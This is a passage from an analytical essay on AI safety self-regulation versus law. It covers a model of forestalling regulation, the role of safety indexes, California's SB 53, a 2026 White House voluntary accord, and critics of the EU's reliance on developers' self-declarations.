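Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30. Companies can prevent the campaign by voluntarily doing something worth 70 to the public. The public is no worse off, because a law would also have left it with 70 after paying for the campaign. The companies avoid stricter rules and the cost of lobbying against them. This is a serious argument for self-regulation, and Maxwell and his colleagues find conditions in which both sides benefit.

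They tested the idea with American data on toxic emissions, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Companies cut their emissions more where the threat was greater, which agrees with the later findings on climate disclosure.

Two of the model's assumptions fit AI poorly. The first is that the public knows what companies are doing, but much of a developer's safety work is private. The second is that companies keep their improvements once the threat has passed. A factory that has installed new equipment has little reason to remove it, but a developer can quickly rewrite its framework, and the four leading companies have all weakened their pause pledges.

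An index can raise or lower the amount companies must do voluntarily to prevent a law. By documenting what companies fail to do, it makes campaigning for the law cheaper. If the cost in the example falls from 30 to 10, companies have to provide 90 instead of 70 to prevent the law. But a flattering index could persuade people that voluntary measures are worth more than they are, and so help prevent a law that would have served them better. The Future of Life Institute's mostly poor grades reduce this danger, although a company can still advertise that it came top.

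Voluntary frameworks didn't prevent laws in California, New York or Illinois. They may have influenced the laws' content, since SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to describe how they follow "industry-consensus best practices". This lets companies help set the standard the law applies to them. It also makes the law easier to pass, because legislators can say they are asking for what responsible companies already do.

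### What an index can give lawmakers

Legislators need both definitions precise enough to enforce and evidence that voluntary measures have fallen short. Both state legislatures found that not all developers' reporting was "consistent and sufficient", and concluded that reporting had to be mandatory. An index can document these gaps company by company, though neither law cites one.

The same people often work on both the indexes and the laws. SB 53 draws on a report on frontier AI that California's governor commissioned, and Rishi Bommasani, who leads the transparency index, was one of the report's lead writers. A bill analysis from the California State Assembly lists Encode Justice, founded by the index panellist Sneha Revanur, as one of SB 53's sponsors. These links make it easy for ideas to move between the indexes and the law, but they don't prove that an index changed any clause of it.

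Indexes could be particularly useful for keeping laws up to date. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, and to aim for definitions that outsiders can verify. An index that covers companies below the legal thresholds could show whether the law leaves out important companies. Its publishers can also test a new indicator for a year or two before legislators make it a legal duty that is hard to repeal.

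### The White House accord and its critics

President Trump has been the most prominent defender of the voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 he signed an accord on advanced AI with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, 2026). The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board safety committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that nobody can enforce it in court.

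The accord promises outside auditing sooner than Illinois requires it. It also includes xAI, which ignored the institute's survey a few months earlier. But the audit's value depends on what the auditor may examine, who sees the findings and what happens if they are bad. The accord is voluntary, as were the White House commitments of 2023. The published documents of the companies that signed those commitments later met only about half of the indicators on average.

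The accord fits the theory of forestalling regulation quite well. It came after a summer of security incidents and a month after the Commission's first requests, when the threat of new rules was unusually high. But the timing doesn't prove why the companies signed. Some may have wanted the auditing anyway, and refusing a president in public is risky.

The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, the earlier state law, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another technology association opposed it unless legislators amended it. These industry groups' opposition doesn't necessarily mean they thought voluntary measures were enough. Anthropic supported the bill, so not all developers opposed it.

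Virkkunen said that competition was pressuring companies to release products they had not tested enough, which is one of the main arguments for legal requirements. That pressure remains under a voluntary accord because a signatory that tests too little can still gain an advantage over one that tests properly. A law can reduce the pressure by imposing the same duty on both, if the regulator catches violations.

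Some of the EU law's supporters think it still relies too much on trust. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, another of the index's graders, pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They asked the EU to check claims about computing power and test results, and to use its powers, up to and including fines and removal from the market. Their complaint is similar to the one about company surveys, but the Commission has the legal power to act on it.

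OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026) and signed the voluntary accord 20 days later. The two positions are compatible if it sees the accord as a stopgap. It had opposed SB 53, so it may prefer one federal law to several state ones. A national law would also bind competitors that make fewer voluntary promises.

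Whether a national law would be stricter than the present system depends largely on which state laws it replaces. According to Cooley, the White House urged Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws, and SB 53 will not apply where federal law overrides it. A national law with real audits and large fines would be much stricter than California's, but one that required only a published framework could cancel the Illinois audits before they begin.
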